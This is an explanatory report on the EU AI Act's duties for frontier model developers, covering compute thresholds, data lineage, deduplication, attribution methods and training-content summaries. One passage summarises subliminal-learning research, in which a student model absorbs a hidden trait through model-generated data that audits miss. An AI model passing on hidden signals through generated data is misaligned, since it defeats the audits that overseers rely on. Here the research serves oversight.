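# Data governance, traceability and lifecycle accountability for frontier AI developers under the EU AI Act

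## Who the rules bind, what they require and from when

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages that run to 2028, or to 2030 for some older public-sector systems. It is structured as product law, with most duties falling on companies that put AI on the EU market and some on organisations that use it. How strict the duties are depends on what the product can do or what people use it for. The Act bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for uses that can seriously affect a person's life, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit.

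A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that can perform many kinds of task and that other companies build into their own products. It contains most of the obligations for the companies that train the most capable of these models, often called frontier developers, though the Act doesn't use that term. The European Commission enforces the chapter through its AI Office. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council amended the Act by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for sensitive uses but left the duties of model developers almost unchanged.

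### Models, systems and the companies behind them

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, contains the definitions that the other rules depend on. An AI system is something a person or organisation can use that infers from its input what prediction, text, recommendation or decision to produce. A model is the trained component inside a system. The law treats a chatbot, a translation tool and a medical records program that use the same model as three separate systems.

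Suppose a company trains a language model and sells access to it. A software firm builds the model into a tool that ranks job applicants, and a bank uses the tool to fill vacancies. The company that trained the model is the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model. The software firm is a *downstream provider* and also the provider of an AI system. The bank is a *deployer*, the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system in its professional activity. One company can hold several of these roles. A developer that offers a chatbot built on its own model is the provider of both, and must meet the rules for models and for systems.

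A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges and wherever it is based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list access through a programming interface, a public download, a mobile app and a copy on a customer's own servers as ways of placing a model on the market. They also list internal use, where the process is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the Union. On that reading, a laboratory that runs part of a paid service on its strongest model has placed that model on the market, even if it never sells the model itself. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a model that serves only research stays outside. Exempt research will be hard to separate from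 internal use that counts as placing on the market when a company uses its best models to build its products.

A developer outside Europe can also stay outside the Act's scope by clearly excluding the EU market. If another firm then builds the model into a system and sells it in the EU, the European Commission treats that firm as the model's provider. The firm would have to document and publicly summarise training data it had probably never seen.

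### Three layers of duty

| Layer | Who carries it | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose models (Articles 53 and 54) | Every provider of such a model, with a partial exemption for open-source models | Technical documentation for the authorities; information for downstream providers; a copyright policy; a public summary of training content; a representative in the EU if the provider is based elsewhere | 2 August 2025, or by 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before that date |
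| Models with systemic risk (Article 55, in addition to Articles 53 and 54) | Providers of the most capable models, open-source or not | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing; assessment and reduction of systemic risks; reports of serious incidents; cybersecurity | The same dates |
| High-risk systems (Articles 8 to 27 and 72) | Providers of the systems, with some duties for deployers | Risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight and quality management; a fundamental rights impact assessment by some deployers; monitoring after the system is on the market | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |

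Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties on top of those for every general-purpose model. The rules for high-risk systems depend instead on how the system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. A chatbot is not a high-risk system just because its model carries systemic risk, and even a small, weak model can be part of one. A frontier developer always has the model duties, but has the system duties only if it also sells a product for one of the sensitive uses.

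Here, *systemic risk* means a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

### Where a model developer's data duties come from

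Article 10 of the AI Act, titled "Data and data governance" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 10 Data and Data Governance*), sets quality criteria for the data behind high-risk AI systems. The Omnibus rewrote its opening paragraph, but the new wording still begins with "High-risk AI systems", according to the copy of the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 10 therefore doesn't cover a general-purpose model as such, however large the model or serious its risks, and the rules on a frontier developer's training data have to be found elsewhere.

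Article 10 can still reach a model developer indirectly. If the developer sells a high-risk system, the article applies to that system. If another company builds the model into a high-risk system, Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the system's provider needs to comply. The system's provider remains legally responsible for the quality of the data, while the model developer has a duty to cooperate. The Omnibus also allows providers of any AI model to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias, but states that this creates no obligation to look for bias.

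A model developer's data duties come from elsewhere. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which carries the text as amended, contains most of them. The developer must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, for the AI Office and national authorities, and give downstream providers the information they need;
- have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular identify and respect *rights reservations*, the statements by which rightsholders refuse the use of their works for text and data mining;
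- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

The AI Act leaves data protection law in place (Article 2(7)), so the requirements of that law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also apply to any personal data in the training set.

The documentation goes to authorities and business customers, the summary goes to the public, and the copyright policy mainly concerns rightsholders. None of these provisions obliges a company to keep one master record of its data. But if a publisher asks whether a developer respected the reservation on its newspaper's website, the developer has to know when its crawler visited the site, what the reservation was that day, whether a later filter removed the pages, and which models were trained on those that remained. The developer needs much the same record to fill in the public summary, tell a downstream provider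 where the data came from, or respond to a person who finds their own details in a model's output.

*Traceable data governance* here means the rules, roles and records that let a developer show where data came from, why it was used, what was done to it and which models it entered. The term does not appear in the Act, but describes what a company needs in order to meet all of the Act's separate duties for a model it keeps changing. In the European Commission's broad view, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run (the main training run that gives the model its general abilities) and includes all later development by the same provider, before and after release, so documentation that was accurate at launch can be out of date after further training.

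### The compute test

A model's layer depends first on how much computation was used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer). Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, when its training used more than 10^25 of these operations.

For many language models the European Commission accepts a simple approximation:

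training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text, often parts of words, on which it trains. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure corrects the parameters. The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens it gives

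6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25

and the model crosses the line. With 15 trillion tokens it would come to 9 × 10^24 and stay below.

A company can instead estimate computation from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed actually used. Either way, the estimate needs to be accurate only to within 30 per cent. For the model above, the true figure could lie anywhere between about 0.8 and 1.6 × 10^25, so it might be under the threshold. The estimate still determines whether the threshold is met, and if it is, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Because companies reserve computing capacity in advance, the Commission wants the estimate before the large run starts.

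The compute total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The total excludes safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger parent model whose abilities the developer then distils into a smaller one. A small model could therefore owe much of its skill to a parent trained with a great deal of compute and still have a low total.

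Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the 10^25 threshold, which was set for the technology of 2023. The Commission had not committed to changing it, although experts and governments had urged it to. It has the power to do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. High-impact capabilities are defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so that standard rises every few months while the threshold stays fixed. The provider of a model just over the threshold can therefore argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model is no longer among the most advanced. But the provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It also cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that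 a model with good mitigations still has the risks they address. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The threshold for counting as a general-purpose model is lower and comes from the European Commission's guidelines, because the Act gives no number. The criterion is training with more than 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. That much compute is roughly what it takes to train a model of one billion parameters on a large amount of data, but the link with size is loose. In the guidelines' examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens uses 7.5 × 10^22 operations and falls below the threshold, while one with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens uses 1.3 × 10^23 and exceeds it. The criterion is only an indication, and a model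 that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 operations.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

Most businesses that work with general-purpose models start from an existing one. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. A Commission spokesperson, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, said that companies making only a small modification should not be "unduly burdened" with all the obligations.

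In the example above, a third of 1.2 × 10^25 is 4 × 10^24 operations, equivalent to training the whole model on nearly seven trillion more tokens. Few fine-tuning projects use close to that much compute, and the European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion at present. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original figure must instead use a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. This fallback is much stricter when the original model is very large, so developers that keep their compute secret pass a legal risk on to customers who modify their models. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, a modifier that knows the figure can use ten times as much compute before becoming a provider as one that does not.

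A modifier that becomes a provider must prepare documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary only for its own modification and the data it added. This limit is sensible because the modifier cannot document what it never saw, but it also means that no single company has to hold the full record of the data behind the finished model. If the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

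### Open-source models

Providers of some open-source models are exempt from part of the first layer of obligations. They do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or information for downstream providers, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and publish its parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and use.

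Many models that their makers describe as open will fail this test. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. It also rules out charging for access, and collecting personal data in exchange for access unless the data is used only for the model's security.

The exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the summary of training content. This makes sense because a company can publish all of a model's weights and reveal almost nothing about the data behind it. The exemption also does not apply to models with systemic risk. Even if anyone could download the model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens for free, its provider would still have to meet every requirement in the first two rows of the table.

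### The timetable and the AI Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by fines, only on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Omnibus did not change this date. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Later development by the same provider counts as part of the same model's life, so an older model that its provider has retrained and updated since August 2025 may keep the later deadline, as long as the provider has not started again with a new pre-training run. Two products released in the same week of 2026 could therefore have different deadlines. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to establish which date applies to each model and to record why.

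The European Commission also says that providers of older models need not retrain them, or make them unlearn material, where that is impossible, where information about the training data no longer exists, or where recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps in the copyright policy and the summary. How candid they are will be clear only once those documents appear.

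The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Parliament and Council adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of those rules would have begun to apply. Its recitals, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities and assessment bodies responsible for checking compliance. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as sensitive, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. High-risk systems on the market before those dates are treated more leniently than older models, because the rules apply to them only if their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

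A frontier developer's own duties are in force and enforceable, while many of the customers that build high-risk products on its models have another year or more before they must show that their data meets Article 10.

### What the guidelines, the template and the Code are worth in law

Three documents from Brussels fill in the Act's general wording, and they differ in force.

The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could reject the one-third rule or the 10^23 criterion. But providers would be unwise to ignore the guidelines, since the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

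The template for the training-content summary has the firmest legal basis of the three. Article 53(1)(d) itself requires a summary "according to a template provided by the AI Office", so a company may not substitute its own format.

The Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary. A provider that signs it and follows the measures in its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security can use this to demonstrate compliance. However, under Article 53(4) only a European harmonised standard, a technical standard drawn up at the European Commission's request, gives a *presumption* of conformity. The Code is meant to serve until such a standard exists. The Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine.

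The guidelines are out of date on the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, which would have given the code general validity across the Union and turned a voluntary text into something close to law. The Omnibus removed this power from Article 56(6), according to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, apparently left over from the earlier version.

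Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company can opt out of individual chapters, though it then loses the benefit of signing for those chapters. Meta, which develops the Llama models, refused to sign, the trade news site PPC Land reported when the guidelines came out. A company may lawfully refuse, but it still has all the same duties. It must explain to the AI Office how it complies by other means, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. The European Commission warns that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

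## Recording where training data came from and what was done to it

A developer has to record its training data while it builds the model, because it can rarely recreate the record afterwards. The AI Act's list of what the finished documentation must contain is the starting point for deciding what to record.

### What Annex XI asks about data

Point 2(c) of Annex XI, Section 1, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires providers to document the data used for training, testing and validation. They must record the type and provenance of the data, its curation methods (such as cleaning and filtering), the number of data points, and their scope and main characteristics. They must also explain how they obtained and selected the data, and what they did to detect unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. The required detail depends on the model's size and risk profile. Of this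 information, Annex XII entitles downstream providers only to the type, provenance and curation methods.

The *Model Documentation Form* in the Code of Practice turns this list into fields to complete. For provenance, the developer ticks whichever of six categories apply: web crawling, publicly available datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data and data collected by other means. The developer also describes in about 300 words how it obtained and selected the data, including any models it used to generate synthetic data. It reports the number of data points to two significant figures for the AI Office and to one for national authorities.

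A developer could complete this form without being able to trace a single newspaper article. Reporting a corpus of 15 trillion tokens to two significant figures leaves a margin of half a trillion either way. The form also asks for measures against unsuitable sources and biases "if any", so a developer that took none can apparently just say so. Developers need the more detailed record to answer the questions that follow. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories also commit to keeping their documentation up to date, which is hard to do from notes assembled once before launch.

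### From intake to released model

*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes data provenance (where data came from) from data lineage (how it changed over time). A developer needs to record both in one chain, and *data lineage* here refers to both.

The chain starts at intake, before anyone processes the data. The entry for each source should hold:

- its name and exact version, such as a dataset revision or the month of a web crawl;
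- when and how the developer obtained it, and from whom;
- the licence, contract or other legal basis for using it;
- its opt-out status, with the date and method of the check;
- a content hash.

A content hash is a short string that a program computes from the data. Identical files always produce the same string, and changing even one comma produces a different one. An auditor can therefore check years later that nobody has altered or replaced the archived file.

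*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of Swiss public institutions reviews training datasets for its open models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team checks each dataset's upstream source, revision and declared licence. When a medical or satellite-image collection combines many smaller datasets, the team approves each one separately instead of relying on the collection's overall licence. It publishes its final decisions in a spreadsheet.

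The opt-out field needs at least three values: permitted, refused and unknown. Many websites state their wishes in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. For MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with images, Xu and colleagues compared two rules. Excluding domains known to refuse removed about 2 per cent of the data, while keeping only domains whose robots.txt file was in their database would have removed about 96 per cent. They chose the first rule, so most of the collection has an unknown status, which a yes-or-no field would have recorded as "permitted". They also report that they cannot filter by domain when a dataset preserves only the address of the image host and not that of the page where the image appeared.

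For every processing step after intake, the developer logs the code version, the settings, the hashes of the input and output data, and the number of documents removed for each reason. These steps discard most of what a crawler collects. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI began the web corpus for its fully open models with 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. Cutting repeated passages then left 9.7 billion documents, less than 4 per cent of the original number.

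The log should also name the data used to build each filter. The Allen Institute scored web pages with a quality classifier whose training examples included WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. Those conversations affected which pages the model was trained on, whether or not the conversations themselves were in the training mixture.

Deduplication needs the most careful log because it deletes the source addresses of dropped copies while the text stays in the corpus. If a program finds an article on five websites, it keeps one copy and drops four. Unless the log links all five, the developer will wrongly tell a publisher whose copy was dropped that its article is not in the corpus.

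Developers use different rules to choose which copy of a duplicated document to keep. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks copies by source priority and document quality, then applies fixed tie-breaking rules. The Allen Institute kept the near-copy with the latest crawl date, which can favour a repost over the original. *FineWeb2* (2025) recorded how many documents each group of duplicates contained. These counts help with later sampling but don't identify the documents. *Institutional Books* (2026) marked duplicate paragraphs in a corpus of digitised books and generally left them in place. That preserves the full history, but it makes the corpus larger and leaves every later user to decide what to do with the duplicates.

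A log that gives only the result of a step may not be enough to repeat it. *SwaFlow* (2026) reused the Allen Institute's public corpus, which marks passages for removal but has no instructions for applying the marks. It left the passages in, so the rebuilt corpus does not match the one used to train the Olmo models. The marks affect 14.3 per cent of the web documents but only 1.63 per cent of the text.

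A model trains on a *mixture* drawn from the cleaned pool, which determines how much of each source a training run uses and how often it repeats. The Allen Institute turned a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens into a mixture of 5.93 trillion. Web text shrank from 8.14 to 4.51 trillion tokens, while code grew from 137 to 409 billion because the mixture repeated it about three times. The record should also name the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because the count depends on it. With a different tokenizer, the *SwaFlow* team counted 6.35 trillion tokens in nearly the same mixture. The mixture also has to stay fixed during a run. Xu and colleagues freeze the list of datasets before each training stage, since a change halfway would make the sampling program silently repeat or skip documents.

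Finally, the developer records each training run's data mixture, code and starting checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters), and links each released model to its run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) mentions MLflow2PROV, a program that extracts such links from common experiment-tracking software.

The starting checkpoint can matter more than the new data. The Swiss team built Apertus 1.5 by further training Apertus 1.0, which had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens. The team applies opt-outs retroactively, so when a site opts out this year, it also removes that site's pages from older crawls. But this affects only the data for future training, and whatever the 1.0 checkpoints learned from those pages carries over into 1.5.

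### Post-training, user and synthetic data

After pre-training, developers use much smaller datasets to teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. They could easily keep a record for every example, but dataset makers constantly build on one another's work and seldom document it fully.

In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced the origins of 83 widely used post-training datasets. They used language models to identify each dataset's sources from documentation, papers and code repositories, then did the same for its ancestors, with experts checking uncertain cases. The resulting family tree contained 430 datasets and 971 links. One dataset, open-instruct-v1, was 46 per cent redundant because the same material had entered by more than one route. Another, Caco-1.3M, had inherited 38 per cent of the questions in Omni-Math, a mathematics test, although its makers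 had never explicitly included the test. A developer that trains on Caco-1.3M and then reports an Omni-Math score will unknowingly overstate its model's ability. Because the method depends on what dataset makers wrote down, it probably misses some links.

For user data, the entry should identify the product and period the conversations came from, and the terms and privacy settings that applied at the time. It also needs a key that lets the developer find one person's conversations if that person later objects. A developer that deletes the key to protect privacy can no longer act on the objection, a conflict that falls under data protection law.

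Synthetic data comes from a model, so the record must name that model and its exact version. The Allen Institute's list for a later training stage partly does this, with separate entries for reasoning examples from Gemini (246 million tokens), QwQ (1.87 billion) and Llama Nemotron (1.25 billion). The history of synthetic data also includes the history of the model that generated it. A developer can link to a full record of that history if it used its own earlier model, but for another company's model it can usually trace only what that company has published.

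Inspecting model-generated training data is a poor substitute for recording which model generated it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts the experiment that raised the concern. Researchers instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) warn that a standard audit of the training data would not catch the hidden signal. They did find a pattern that might help future audits in the gradients, which are the adjustments the data would cause in a model. The danger may be limited, because the first paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the model. But naming the generating model takes one line,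 and a developer that omits it cannot check later whether the problem applies.

### A worked example

In this example, a developer trains model B on four sources, one of which is a set of exercises written by its predecessor, model A. The table gives token counts in billions. All the numbers are invented, though the losses from the web crawl roughly follow the Allen Institute's.

| Source | At intake | After opt-outs | After filters | After deduplication | Passes | Trained on |
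|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl, March 2026 | 20,000 | 19,000 | 3,800 | 950 | 1 | 950 |
| Licensed news archive | 40 | 40 | 36 | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| User conversations, 2025 | 25 | 20 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Exercises from model A | 100 | 100 | 40 | 25 | 2 | 50 |
| Total | 20,165 | 19,160 | 3,882 | 1,010 | | 1,100 |

The news archive makes up 0.2 per cent of the data at intake but 8 per cent of what the model trained on, so describing the sources by their size at intake would mislead readers. The developer can report either 1.1 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or 1.0 trillion distinct tokens, and should record which figure it chose.

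Now a publisher asks the developer to remove 1,200 articles that appeared on its website. The intake record shows all 1,200 in the web crawl. The filters discarded 300 of them. Of the other 900, deduplication kept 400 at the publisher's address and dropped 500 as copies. The retained copies of those 500 articles are in the licensed archive for 200 and on other websites for 300. Model B therefore trained on the text of 900 articles, but a search for the publisher's address in the final corpus would find only 400.

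The licence may cover the 200 archive copies, each of which B was trained on three times. The developer deletes the other 700 texts from the corpus and adds them to a block list so that the next crawl does not collect them again.

The developer then turns to the run log to find the affected models:

- B trained on the articles directly. So did B-Chat, which the developer made from B by post-training.
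- Model A trained on an older crawl with 600 of the same articles. Because A wrote some of B's exercises, B would keep an indirect link to the articles even if the developer retrained it on the cleaned web data.
- B-Mini, a small model trained only on B's answers, never saw an article, but it descends from models that did.
- A speech model with a separate mixture and no shared ancestor is unaffected.

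The trace shows which models were exposed to the articles. The developer has to test those models to learn whether any can still reproduce an article. What the developer owes the publisher depends on copyright law.

### One record per document, domain or dataset

How much of this a developer can do depends on whether it keeps records for each document, web domain or dataset. The sizes below are rough estimates that assume 200 bytes for each of the Allen Institute's 252.6 billion web documents (enough for a hash, an address, a date and some status codes), one kilobyte for each of 50 million web domains, and ten kilobytes for each of 500 datasets.

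| One record per | Estimated size | What the developer can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 50 terabytes | Whether a page entered a run, at which step it dropped out, which copy survived | Short passages quoted in other documents |
| Domain | 50 gigabytes | How much came from a website, and its opt-out status on a given date | Which pages, and copies on other websites |
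| Dataset | 5 megabytes | Categories and licences for the official forms | Anything about one website, work or person |

If the developer in the example had kept one record per dataset, it could have told the publisher only that it had used a web crawl. It would have found the 400 articles with records per domain, but missed the 500 whose text survived elsewhere.

Fifty terabytes is more than the 36.5 terabytes of text in the Allen Institute's finished web corpus, but storing it would cost only about $1,300 a month, assuming a price of $25 per terabyte. For comparison, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) needed 40 terabytes of fast disk for an index that lets users search 4.6 trillion training tokens word for word. The engineering work of carrying a document's identifier through every program in the pipeline probably costs more than the storage.

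A sensible compromise is to keep a record of each document that passes the filters, including duplicates the developer later drops, and only counts per domain for the rest. On the same assumptions, that takes about 8 terabytes. The developer could still handle the publisher's request, except that it could not say which rule had excluded each of the 300 rejected articles.

### Old crawls and surviving copies

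Keeping good records from now on does not fix gaps in older ones. According to *Apertus* (2025), the Swiss team behind the first Apertus models collected websites' robots.txt files as they stood in January 2025 and applied them to crawls from 2013 to 2024. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of those in other languages. Some sites had gone offline by then, and the team treated data as usable where no file was available. The method follows each owner's latest known preference, but it cannot show what the file contained on the day of the crawl, which a developer would need to prove that it complied at the time.

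Reused datasets add further gaps. The Allen Institute's arXiv papers, for example, came from a dataset called Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken them from another called RedPajama. Someone may have dropped an address, a date or a licence at each handover.

Duplicates are a separate weakness because developers can remove only the copies they find. Most pipelines compare whole documents, although repeated content often covers only part of one, as *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out. Developers also tend to split a large corpus into shards and search within each, so they can miss copies that fall in different shards. The Allen Institute used 32 shards to look for near-copies. In *K2-V2* (2025), deleting exact copies shrank the corpus by about 17 per cent to 40.21 billion documents, and a later search still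 found documents that differed only in formatting or a few words.

These leftovers matter because models still memorise text from them. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found in 2024 that near-copies add to memorisation at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies, according to *Merlin* (2026). A developer that removes an article by its hash but leaves ten lightly edited reposts has done very little to reduce memorisation of it.

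### Tracing an answer back to its training data

Often the person with a complaint has only a model's answer and wants to know where it came from. The simplest method is to search the training data for the answer's wording. Liu and colleagues built a tool that finds verbatim matches for passages of an answer in about 4.5 seconds on average. It works only for someone who holds the whole corpus, and its developers warn users not to read a match as the cause of the answer. It also fails easily when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that on code with renamed variables, the tool was ineffective for passages longer than 15 tokens, where a method based on overlapping fingerprints did much better.

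*Training-data attribution* in the stricter sense estimates how a model's answer would have differed without a particular document in its training data. Retraining the model without the document would show this directly, but it takes far too much computation to do routinely. Even a limited check of this kind took about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar. Researchers therefore rely on approximations, most of which compare the gradient of a training document with that of the answer.

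Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how well these approximations work. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. When a single document stated a fact, a method called TRAK found that document about 90 per cent of the time. When 50 differently worded documents stated it, TRAK found fewer than 10 per cent of them. The success rate of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Keyword search did well throughout, helped by the unusual names in the invented facts.

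Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to averaging over all the words in a document, which weakens the signal from the few that carry the fact. By changing the scoring formula and counting only the highest-scoring words, they raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. However, they tested this on a small model with a small set of known documents. In web data, thousands of pages may repeat a fact, and nobody knows which are the correct ones to find.

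The methods also give conflicting results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim about which data mattered. A court or regulator should be wary of a single attribution score from either side.

Removing data with a high attribution score may not change a model's behaviour much. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which deleting the 10 per cent of documents with the most apparent influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. The paper adds that evidence of what data contributed never gives a developer permission to train on it. Nor does a low score prove that a text was absent from the training data. To show whether it trained on a text, a developer needs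 the intake record and the run log.

Two proposals would create this evidence during training, so they don't help with models that already exist. *DebugLM* (2026) describes training a model on source tags so that it can identify the origin of its output. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes cryptographic proofs that a fine-tuning run used the data its developer declared.

### Documentation standards and automatic checks

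Developers can use existing formats, and *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) surveys the main options. Datasheets for Datasets, Model Cards and IBM's FactSheets are structured descriptions of a dataset, a model or an AI service, and AI Cards are a machine-readable version designed with the AI Act in mind. All of them describe a product at one moment and don't record later changes. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage AI but leaves the technical means open. TS 104 008, a 2026 specification from the European standards body ETSI, covers continuous auditing, but it is not a harmonised standard and so gives no presumption of conformity.

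Paul and Nandy wrote 43 pass-or-fail checks for companies that build systems on someone else's model. The checks run automatically before, during and after each deployment. Seven concern data lineage, at three levels. For the base model, the software checks that the provider's public training summary exists in machine-readable form. For fine-tuning data, it looks for the source of every example, who annotated it and which filters the company applied. For documents that the system looks up while in use, it checks for a content hash and a version, because the documents can change every day while the model stays the same.

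The checks were tried on two products: an advisory chatbot in a regulated sector, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, and a marketing-text generator built on a 70-billion-parameter model. On the chatbot, the software and its human reviewers found the same eight problems as a manual audit, in 18 hours instead of 72. One problem was that a third of the 42,000 fine-tuning examples had no recorded source. Such a check can confirm that a field has an entry, but not that the entry is true. For the base model, it can confirm only that a summary exists.

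Neither product involved training a large model from scratch, so the test has little bearing on frontier developers. The open projects provide better evidence. Estimated at six operations per parameter per token, training took about 7 × 10^24 operations for the larger Apertus 1.5 model, which used 17 trillion tokens, and about 10^24 for the largest Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters. Both fall below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. Still, 17 trillion tokens is roughly as much data as frontier developers handle, which suggests that volume alone does not justify missing records. The open projects avoid the harder cases by relying mostly on public data. A company that also trains on licensed archives, its users' conversations and the output of its own unreleased models has more to record, and outsiders have far less information to check its records against.

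## Publishing the summary of training content

The training-content summary is the only account of a model's data that the AI Act requires providers to publish. Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which followed a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. Under Recital 107, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise their rights under EU law. The Commission also intends it for people whose personal data a developer may have collected, researchers, and companies that want to judge how diverse a model's data is before building on the model.

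The summary covers all data used at every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, whether or not copyright protects it. It does not cover documents that a model only retrieves while answering a question, unless the developer also trains the model on them.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is a good example because the company uses every kind of source the form covers. The summary is dated 29 July 2026, four days before the AI Office gained the power to impose fines.

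### Provider, model and amount of data

The form's opening fields identify the provider, the exact model version, any earlier model it modifies and the date it went on the EU market. OpenAI gives 23 April 2026 as the market date for GPT-5.5. The summary was due by then, but this one is labelled "v1" and dated more than three months later. OpenAI also applies it to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, although the form requires the name of each version covered and a provider can hardly know in advance what data it will add.

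The provider then ticks a size band for each kind of data:

| Kind of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio and video, each | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

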